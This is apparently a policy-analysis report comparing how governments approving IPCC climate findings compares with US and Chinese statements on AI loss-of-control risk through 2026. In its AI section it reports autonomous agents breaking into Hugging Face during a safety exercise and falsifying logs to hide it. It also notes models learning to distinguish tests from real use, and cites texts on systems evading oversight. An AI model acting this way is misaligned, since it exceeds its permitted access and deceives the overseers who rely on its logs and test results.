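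Approval is also supposed to win governments over, but there is little evidence that it does. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* notes that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the key messages of IPCC summaries. As its title indicates, the UK parliamentarians it studied underestimated how soon global emissions need to peak, even though their government had sent delegates to every approval session and their Parliament had passed the net-zero target. Officials may become committed to a text during a week of negotiation without passing much of it on to legislators.

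Approval probably helped most by discouraging governments from challenging the science in court. In all four cases, governments contested their duties but not the Panel's main findings. A government's lawyer who called a finding unfounded would have had to explain why the same government had approved it. But lawyers also avoid arguments they expect to lose, and by 2019 few would have expected to win by disputing that emissions cause warming. The rulings record that governments did not dispute the science, but do not explain why.

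## Whether approved climate findings constrained Washington and Beijing

Governments rarely contested the Panel's findings in court, where a judge could ask them for evidence. A president giving a television interview or a ministry deciding how many coal plants to permit faces no such demand. The American and Chinese governments' statements and actions at home are therefore a harder test of whether approving a finding constrains a government.

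Washington and Beijing both had some reason to regard the findings as their own, because an American scientist, Susan Solomon, and a Chinese scientist, Qin Dahe, co-chaired the working group that assessed the physical science in 2007. The table applies the tests of non-denial, political acceptance and action to what followed.

| Government | Avoided denial | Accepted politically | Acted because of the findings |
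|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007–09 (Bush) | Mostly | Yes, in general terms | Barely |
| United States, 2009–17 (Obama) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through regulation |
| United States, 2017–21 (Trump) | No | Refused | No, it weakened existing rules |
| United States, 2021–25 (Biden) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| United States, 2025–26 (Trump) | No, though its environment agency dropped an attack on the science | Refused | No, it repealed existing rules |
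| China, 2007–26 | Yes, with one lapse | Yes, most clearly in 2021 | Possibly, but hard to attribute |

The American results change with the president, even though the first four of these administrations all took part in approving summaries. The Chinese results have changed much less.

### Washington under four administrations

When governments approved the first IPCC summary of 2007, President George W. Bush's energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, said the administration agreed with it but still opposed mandatory limits on emissions. In a joint statement that June, Bush and the other Group of Eight leaders took account of the science in the recent IPCC reports and said that global emissions had to stop rising and then fall substantially. This was clearer political acceptance than anything the United States agreed to in Katowice.

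The acceptance did not extend to numbers that might apply to the United States. At the climate conference in Bali in December 2007, the European Union wanted the decision to mention the Panel's range of 25–40% for cuts in developed countries' emissions by 2020. The United States and several others resisted, and governments settled on a footnote citing the pages of the IPCC report that contained the range.

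The next assessment's findings supported a policy Barack Obama had already chosen. He announced his climate plan in June 2013, three months before governments approved the first of the assessment's summaries. His administration approved the summaries in 2013 and 2014, and Secretary of State John Kerry cited them as grounds for urgent action. In November 2014 the administration pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and in 2015 it finished limits on CO2 from power plants.

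Donald Trump's first administration approved the 1.5°C summary on 6 October 2018 and disclaimed endorsement the same day. Eight days later, Trump said on *60 Minutes* that he did not know that climate change was man-made, and that the climate would probably change back. The disclaimer let the State Department say that it had never endorsed the summary's opening finding on human-caused warming, but Trump had cast doubt on the finding itself.

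In November 2018, US federal agencies published their own assessment, which projected substantial damage to the country's economy if warming continued unchecked. Trump said he didn't believe it. A president willing to publicly reject his own agencies' work is unlikely to feel bound by a text his delegates negotiated in South Korea.

Joe Biden's administration approved the summaries of the sixth assessment between August 2021 and March 2023. It regularly cited the science, and Congress passed very large subsidies for clean energy in 2022. As under Obama, the main commitment came before the summaries, with Biden pledging in April 2021, four months before the first one, to halve emissions from their 2005 level by 2030. In March 2023, a week before governments agreed the final summary, his administration approved Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. That summary states that existing fossil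 fuel infrastructure, without additional abatement, would emit more CO2 than the remaining budget for 1.5°C allows. The project went ahead although no one in the administration disputed this finding.

The second Trump administration then ordered American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC and the IPCC.

### How IPCC findings entered American law

The clearest case of an IPCC assessment affecting American policy involved the Clean Air Act of 1970. Section 202(a) requires the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This scientific judgment is known as an endangerment finding, and once it is made, the EPA must regulate.

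In 2003 the EPA turned down a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act covered only local pollution, and it cited "complex and still evolving science", even though governments, including the American one, had approved the summaries of the IPCC's third assessment two years earlier. The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in April 2007. *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026), explains that general objections to regulation were not enough under the ruling. The EPA could avoid further action only by determining that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or by giving a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

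The EPA began collecting the evidence that year. In December 2007 it emailed a draft finding to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. This shows that they took the finding seriously, since opening the email would have made the decision harder to put off. In July 2008 the agency published its draft technical document for public comment without making a finding. According to EPA (2009), the official text of the eventual finding, that draft "relied heavily" on the IPCC's 2007 report, along with work by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, and a few federal climate assessments.

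The EPA made the endangerment finding in December 2009, under Obama. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. The previous administration had approved the 2007 summaries but did not act on them. Its approval still left a text that the Obama administration could use, and did.

The EPA said in its technical document that it had relied on the major assessments, including the IPCC's, partly because American agencies had reviewed and formally accepted them, commissioned them or helped to write them. It also attached the IPCC's procedures, with their definitions of approval and acceptance, to its response to public comments. This illustrates the ownership argument, since officials can more easily use an international report in domestic law if their own government took part in approving it.

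The EPA could perhaps have made a sufficient case for its finding from American sources alone, since it added the results of 11 new federal assessments between July 2008 and April 2009. But those sources drew on much of the same research as the IPCC, and leaving out the IPCC's assessment, the largest of that research, would have looked odd.

The wording of the 2007 summary also mattered. In 2009 the EPA judged that the build-up of greenhouse gases from human activity was "very likely" the root cause of the observed climate change. The 2007 summary had used the same term, which China and Saudi Arabia had tried to weaken. The EPA supported its judgment with its own account of the evidence, so a weaker summary might not have changed the outcome, though it would have given opponents a sentence to quote.

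### The appeals court's ruling of 2012

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued, among other things, that the EPA had improperly delegated its judgment to the IPCC and the American assessment bodies. The court called this "little more than a semantic trick", because the EPA had evaluated how each body produced its reports, reviewed the contents and considered how much scientific agreement they represented. The agency had then used the reports as evidence for its own decision. The judges added that the EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question.

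The challengers also argued that the science was too uncertain. The court answered that the Act is precautionary, so the agency did not have to wait for certainty. The court also held that the agency could decide whether a danger existed without weighing the costs of regulation or people's ability to adapt, because those questions concern what to do about the danger.

This gave the IPCC's work a secure place in American law, but only as evidence. The court did not suggest that the United States had committed itself to the findings by approving the summaries. It also explained that judges defer greatly to an agency when it evaluates scientific data within its expertise. That deference can help an agency reverse a finding as well as make one, if the agency can show a rational basis for its view.

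The EPA's 2009 endangerment finding required nothing of industry by itself, but it was the legal basis for later rules. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) traces its use from the first limits on cars in 2010 to rules for power plants in 2015 and for methane from oil and gas in 2016. A separate finding on aircraft referred back to it. Trump's first administration weakened several of these rules but left the finding in place. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the finding supported vehicle standards under three successive administrations.

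### The repeal in 2026

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered a review of the finding. The EPA proposed to rescind it in August 2025, this time disputing the science. The agency argued that the causes and effects of climate change were too uncertain to support the finding, and it drew on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticize the "conventional narrative on climate change". Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the panel. On 30 January 2026 a federal court ruled that the panel had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

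Two weeks later, on 12 February, the EPA announced the final repeal, which omitted the attack on climate science. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the published rule, states that the agency is "not finalizing the additional bases for repeal" in its proposal. According to Tandon and colleagues, a footnote says the EPA does not rely on the five scientists' report for any part of its decision.

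The agency gave legal and practical reasons instead. It now reads section 202(a) as covering only pollution, such as smog, that harms people through local or regional exposure. It argues that a decision of such importance needs clearer authority from Congress. It also contends that limiting emissions from American vehicles is futile, because even eliminating all their greenhouse gas emissions would change global temperature and sea level by an amount within the margin of error. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the saving in vehicle costs at over $1.3 trillion.

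Kranz and colleagues argue that the repeal still rests on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. In 2007 the Supreme Court described the same emissions as a "meaningful contribution" by any standard. The rule also comes close to denial when it describes the links between emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" for the purposes of the Act. An official could reply that this phrase describes a legal threshold and contradicts no sentence the United States has approved, which is probably correct on a strict reading.

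Unlike the argument about uncertainty, the futility argument is compatible with everything in the IPCC summaries. The Panel does not say what share of global emissions is too small to be worth cutting, so almost any country can divide its emissions into sectors and call each one negligible. A summary that governments had approved without changing any wording would have the same weakness.

The EPA avoided the science, but Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the White House event where the agency announced the repeal (Chemnick 2026, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*). The second Trump administration therefore narrowly passes the test of non-denial in the legal text but fails it in the president's speech.

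The contrast is perhaps the best evidence that something constrained the administration. It wanted to dispute the science, proposed to do so and then gave up. But IPCC approval does not seem to have been the reason. Legal experts whom Tandon and colleagues cite think the EPA was preparing for litigation, in which it would have had to defend its scientific claims before judges. Carbon Brief's fact-check had found over 100 misleading or false statements in the five scientists' report, and the court's ruling had made the report even harder to rely on. Strong evidence and the prospect of judicial review are enough to explain why the administration gave up. If approval contributed, it did so indirectly, by helping to make the IPCC reports the standard against which judges would compare any rival account.

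The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and the litigation continues. Health and environmental groups, a group of young people and an electric vehicle association filed challenges in February. A coalition of 24 states, ten cities and five counties followed in March. In April, states and campaign groups also asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analyses performed too late for public comment. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports a further complaint about procedure in June. On 5 October a panel of the appeals court refused the young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during their case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), but the refusal does not settle whether the repeal is lawful.

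For now the repeal covers only vehicles. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it leaves the rules on power plants and on methane from oil and gas in place, though the Harvard program expects the EPA to target those too. The program also points out that if the courts agree that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, a future administration could not use the Act to regulate them, however strong the science became. Congress would have to pass a new law. A repeal based on scientific doubt would have been easier to reverse, because a later administration could have reviewed the evidence again.

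### What Beijing has sought in the Panel

China has contested the wording of IPCC summaries as persistently as the United States has. Its main interventions in 2014 and in Incheon concerned who caused the problem and who should pay to solve it, but its 2007 attempt to weaken "very likely" concerned the physical science itself.

Outside the Panel, China also retreated mildly from the 2007 summary it had approved. In January 2010, a month after the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, its chief climate negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, told reporters in New Delhi that there was an alternative view in which natural cycles caused climate change, and that governments should keep an open mind about it. He acknowledged that the mainstream view was that fossil fuels were the cause.

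Chinese leaders have since treated human-caused warming as settled. Tandon and colleagues describe a cartoon that the state news agency Xinhua published after the American repeal in February 2026, in which Uncle Sam steers an old car away from "green development" and towards a burning city under clouds marked "greenhouse gas catastrophe". Beijing would now find it more awkward to question the science, partly because it has used the science to criticise Washington. That constraint comes more from China's public statements and its rivalry with the United States than from anything it approved in the IPCC.

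### The 2060 pledge and the 2035 target

On 22 September 2020 Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would aim for its CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 and for carbon neutrality before 2060. This was China's first promise to eliminate its net emissions.

Research on 1.5°C did play a part in the preparation. From 2019, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing led a study of long-term emissions pathways with over a dozen other Chinese research organizations. Xie, who had left his post as chief negotiator and would return to it in 2021, headed the institute. Its researchers presented their results in October 2020, about three weeks after Xi's speech. They had modelled China's emissions under 2°C and 1.5°C limits, and in the 1.5°C pathway CO2 emissions reached net zero around 2050.

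This shows that people with access to the leadership had studied what 1.5°C would require, but not that their work determined the pledge. Xi's date of 2060 is a decade later than the one in the institute's 1.5°C pathway, and midway between the 2018 summary's global net-zero dates for 1.5°C and 2°C. China could defend 2060 as its fair share of a 1.5°C effort, if richer countries reached net zero earlier, or as an ambitious contribution to 2°C. Xi mentioned neither limit when he announced the date.

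There were other reasons for the research and for the timing of the pledge. The decision that adopted the Paris Agreement had invited every country to submit a long-term strategy by 2020. European leaders had pressed Xi for a neutrality goal at a video summit eight days before the speech. Trump attacked China over pollution in his own address to the Assembly the same day, so the pledge also made a useful contrast.

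There are few sources on how China decided. The Communist Party's leadership does not publish its deliberations on such questions, and no public record shows who proposed the 2060 target, which alternatives the leaders considered or what they read beforehand. Most of what outsiders know comes from official speeches, the published research and interviews with advisers, who have some interest in presenting their work as influential. In the American case, anyone can read the draft technical document, the public comments, the agency's replies and the court's judgment. An IPCC finding may have mattered as much in Beijing as in Washington without leaving evidence that outsiders can check.

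China's next target is easier to assess because it is numerical. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 and try to do better. This was China's first target for an absolute cut, and it covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. It does not name the peak year, so the government could make it easier to meet by letting emissions rise a little further first.

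The target falls well short of a 1.5°C pathway. The Dubai decision, which China had joined, put the necessary global cut at 60% from 2019 to 2035. China emits somewhat more than a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases, and a cut of 10% from its peak would leave its emissions at roughly their 2019 level. For the world to reach 60%, other countries would have to cut theirs by about four-fifths over the same 16 years. China can reasonably argue that it should cut less than the global average because its historical emissions per head are smaller, but other countries would still have to cut more to meet the global figure.

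China also has a record of meeting or beating cautious targets, so it may exceed 10%. If it does, cheap solar panels and electric cars will probably have contributed more than the IPCC did.

### The Glasgow declaration of 2021

On 10 November 2021, three days before the Glasgow conference ended, the United States and China published the Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, the closest climate precedent for a joint finding by the two governments. They said they were "alarmed by reports including" the IPCC's physical science report of that August, and they recognized "the seriousness and urgency of the climate crisis".

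Both governments meet the test of political acceptance here. In a political declaration they wrote themselves, they cited as a reason for concern an assessment whose summary they had approved three months earlier. The declaration names the report but none of its findings, so neither government committed itself to a number there. Both did so a few days later, along with the other parties, in the Glasgow Climate Pact.

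The two governments also made promises, and their record in carrying them out is uneven:

- They agreed to set up a working group that would meet regularly. Two years later, in a joint statement issued after talks at Sunnylands in California, they were still promising to put it into operation. It met in Washington and Beijing in 2024.
- China said it would draw up a national plan to control methane. It published one in November 2023, without an overall figure for cutting emissions.
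- China said it would reduce its coal consumption during the five-year plan for 2026–30. In the meantime, after power shortages in 2021, it permitted over 100 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2022 alone.
- The United States restated its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035, which the second Trump administration has abandoned.
- Both intended to submit targets for 2035 in 2025. The Biden administration submitted its own in December 2024, a cut of 61–66% from the 2005 level, a month before Trump took office and discarded it. China's followed in 2025.

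The cooperation was easy to interrupt. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, including the suspension of climate talks with the United States. Xi and Biden agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali that November, and Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, travelled to Beijing for formal talks in July 2023. The Sunnylands statement followed in November 2023. The second Trump administration did not continue the cooperation.

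While the talks were suspended, neither government retracted what it had said about the science. China could stop the talks without disputing any IPCC finding, because agreeing that a problem is serious does not oblige a government to keep meeting about it. China's choice of this penalty also suggests that Beijing thought Washington valued the talks more than Beijing did. If Beijing saw cooperation on a shared danger as a favour to Washington, recognizing the danger had not constrained it much.

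### Domestic interests as the rival explanation

A sceptic would say that domestic interests explain nearly all of this, and that governments cited the findings when convenient. The timing supports this view. American policy changed with the president, in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, not when governments approved a new summary. Obama and Biden both announced their main plans before the assessments they later cited in support.

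China's choices are also easy to explain without the IPCC. China imports most of its oil and dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, so it has strong reasons to want an economy that runs on electricity. When power ran short in 2021, it turned back to coal, although it had approved the latest IPCC summary only that August.

Even American emissions seem to depend less on the endangerment finding and the rules that rely on it than the fight over the finding implies. Tandon and colleagues cite projections by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, for a case in which the EPA removes 31 regulatory policies, including the finding and those rules. Emissions would still fall to 26–35% below their 2005 level by 2035, compared with 32–44% if the policies stayed. The difference of roughly six to nine percentage points is a lot of carbon dioxide, but cheap gas and renewables account for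 much of the decline in either case. More coal capacity has closed under Trump than under any other president, despite his support for coal.

The endangerment finding itself is harder for the sceptic to explain. The Obama administration wanted to regulate, but the Act required a scientific judgment that could survive in court. The Bush White House did not want to regulate, and it left an email unopened to avoid receiving such a judgment. The second Trump administration could not simply assert that the science was wrong, or at least decided that trying was too risky. In each case the findings affected what the government could do, because a statute made regulation depend on a scientific question and judges were prepared to enforce the answer. China has no comparable mechanism that outsiders can observe.

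The sceptic also separates interests from findings too sharply. A government's interest in limiting warming depends on how much damage it expects, and it learns about that largely from science. The IPCC quite possibly influenced both governments in this way over decades, without any single decision showing it.

None of this suggests that approval itself had much effect. The best evidence that it helped is the EPA's remark in 2009 that American agencies had reviewed and formally accepted the reports the EPA relied on, but the officials who wrote that remark already wanted to regulate.

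## What the United States and China have already put their names to on AI risk

The United States and China have approved many findings on climate change, but they have not yet both approved the wording of any evidence-based finding on loss of control of AI. The existing texts are either expert assessments whose wording governments were not asked to agree on, or political statements that governments signed with no assessment attached. None of the texts below creates a legal duty.

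| Kind | Text and date | Drafter | United States | China | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert findings no government approved | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Independent experts | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser | Loss of control is a hypothetical future scenario, and experts disagree about its likelihood |
| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Independent experts | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser | Current systems lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
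| | UN scientific panel on AI, appointed February 2026 | 40 experts | Voted against the appointments | Voted for them | Left to the experts |
| Findings governments approved | None | | | | |
| Political statements | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK as host, with the signatories | Signed | Signed | Risks may arise from "unintended issues of control" |
| | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and UK as hosts, with the signatories | Signed | Did not sign | Systems might "evade human oversight" |
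| | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Both governments, in separate accounts | Affirmed | Affirmed | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France as host, with the signatories | Refused | Signed | Nothing on loss of control |
| | New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | India as host, with the signatories | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing on loss of control |
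| | Trump–Xi summit outcomes, September 2026 | Both governments, in separate accounts | Announced a dialogue and incident channel | Announced the same, under another name | Nothing in the agreed points |
| | Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | No joint text | Humans must be involved in major military actions | AI must remain under human control | Differs between the two accounts |

### What the experts wrote, and who stood behind it

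The International AI Safety Report came out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The UN, the EU, the OECD and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on drafts.

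Governments' role was limited to commenting. The first edition states that its writers had "full discretion over its content", and a disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Unlike in the IPCC, governments neither approve nor accept any of the text, so an official who dislikes a sentence can point to the disclaimer.

Both editions define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition reported broad agreement among experts that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but wide disagreement about how likely it was within the next several years. The 2026 edition kept the judgment about existing systems but found that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to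 distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust.

The most serious incident so far happened after the 2026 edition came out. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The agents acted outside human direction, but people regained control, so the incident meets only part of the 2026 edition's definition.

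According to Bengio, the Trump administration commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to put its name to the final one. It is not clear whether the administration objected to the content or wanted less to do with international bodies in general. China again nominated an adviser, which shows some willingness to be associated with the work but falls well short of accepting the findings.

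The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a larger role in choosing the experts but no more say over the text. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and may cover only civilian AI. They are to write one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost the IPCC's wording. Governments appoint the members and discuss the report at a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the resolution does not provide for a session where they approve the report's wording.

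In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, so American scientists will help write reports for a body their government voted against. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without calling for a vote.

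Scientists from the two countries have agreed on wording about human control of AI. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed a statement proposing red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement is more a recommendation than a finding, and neither government has adopted it, but it suggests that disagreement among experts is not the main obstacle to a joint text.

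### What governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to a finding that both governments approved. Its signatories, 28 countries and the EU, state that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted from it. They also see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

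However, the declaration does not rest on an assessment. The British government had published a discussion paper on the risks a week earlier, but the signatories did not approve it. Nobody can check the declaration's sentence on control the way IPCC authors check a disputed line, because there are no underlying chapters to check it against. And since the signatories agreed only that risks "may arise", almost no later evidence could contradict the sentence.

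Six months after Bletchley, ministers in Seoul agreed on a more specific text, in which they recognized that severe risks could come from a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States signed it, but China did not. If China had signed, the Seoul wording would have been more useful than Bletchley's for holding it to what it had agreed.

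On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already published this policy in 2022, but China had not publicly made the commitment before. An outsider can in principle tell what would violate it, which is not true of anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But the commitment is a rule about who decides, and contains no finding about how likely AI systems are to escape control. A government could agree to it without thinking escape is likely, for example because it fears that a computer would mistake a flock of birds for a missile.

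The next two summits moved away from the subject. The Paris statement of February 2025 calls for safe and trustworthy AI but does not mention loss of control. China signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that it did too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His speech is better evidence of the administration's attitude to the risk than the refusal to sign, because the statement contained no finding on loss of control for the United States to reject.

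A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, along with more than 80 other countries and organizations. It covers access to AI, skills, energy use and voluntary measures to make AI systems trustworthy. Michael Kratsios, an American official, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently thought that position was consistent with the declaration, and it probably is.

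### The dialogue with two names

When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. The Biden administration had already held one round in Geneva in 2024. The new talks began in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing them under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the delegations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

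This arrangement gives the talks access to senior people. It also makes the talks part of the same negotiation as tariffs, whereas climate policy has a separate body for settling questions of fact.

Later in September, Xi met Trump in Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about incidents, and a November deadline for the next exchange. China's foreign ministry announced the same arrangements but described the dialogue as being about artificial intelligence. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) uses the Chinese name, which translates as the "China–US AI Dialogue".

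The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that Beijing "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This is close to what climate negotiators call "taking note". A few days later, the ministry's spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

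Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the White House uses it for AI in general. If both governments approved a joint text about the risks of "super intelligence", one could read it as covering chatbots already on sale and the other as covering only machines that do not yet exist.

The published points of agreement contain nothing on loss of control, though both sides have raised the subject. Xi told Trump in Washington that people must keep control of AI technology, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Yeni Şafak reports that the possible topics Bessent mentioned for later talks included uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

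The incident channel may eventually require the two governments to be more precise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Before the channel could work, each government would need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

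An agreed threshold would require both governments to define an AI accident serious enough to report to a rival, which neither had to do at Bletchley. It would still not be a finding about how likely such accidents are. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

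### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on American television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

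The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation in advance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

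Both accounts could be accurate, since Beijing may have chosen to summarize the same conversation more cautiously than Bessent did. But without an agreed text, nobody can quote the understanding to Beijing or to a later American administration. In February 2026, both governments had also declined to join a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times assumed in September that the White House meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. UDN reported a separate round of talks set for 27 November, and on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government is known to have confirmed since then that the round happened, and no joint text from it has appeared. The next obvious opportunity is the leaders' meeting at the G20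 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether signing at Bletchley constrained anyone

Three years is long enough to compare what the two governments signed at Bletchley with what they did next.

The Biden administration's main action on AI risk was an order, issued two days before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He did not have to renounce the declaration to do so, because it lets each country choose its own approach to regulation.

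Some of the work continued under Trump. His administration kept the institute that Biden's had set up to test advanced models, but removed the word "safety" from its name and put more emphasis on national security. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for research on how to control AI systems. These measures fit the declaration, but the administration justified them on grounds of American security and competitiveness, so there is little reason to think that signing the declaration led to them.

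American officials have come close to denying the risk. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He meant predictions that one system would rapidly improve itself and leave its competitors behind. The Bletchley Declaration contains no such prediction. Trump was milder when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

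Those remarks don't contradict the declaration Biden's administration signed, and neither does Trump's opposition, in the same speech, to "any form of globalist regulation". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The United States therefore narrowly passes the test of non-denial, but mainly because so few statements would contradict the declaration.

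The administration takes AI risk more seriously in 2026 than it did in Paris, at least in its dealings with China. The attack on Hugging Face in July and the growing power of the models are more plausible explanations than the declaration, which probably didn't cause the change. The attack cannot have started the talks, though, because the governments had agreed to them two months earlier.

China has been more consistent, but the Bletchley summit explains little of that either. Two weeks before it, Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and his words to Trump in 2026 continue that line. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee went further, listing among future risks that AI might try to seize control from humans. But that document is guidance for industry, and most of China's binding rules on AI concern content,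 data and labelling. Beijing also declined to sign the more specific text in Seoul, so its consistency has mostly been in general statements.

Both governments resolved at Bletchley to cooperate on these risks, but they have continued to compete. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This breaks no promise, since the signatories never agreed to share technology or slow down. But it shows that Washington regards Chinese AI as one of the dangers, which makes a shared description of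 the risk harder to write.

There is little sign that either government has used the other's signature against it, as one would expect if the signatures were a political liability. When the United States and nine partners signed a pact on AI supply chains in November 2026, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groupings, as VOA reports. In other statements, China has called for a central UN role. In these complaints, China objects to exclusion and does not accuse Washington of going back on what it recognized in 2023.

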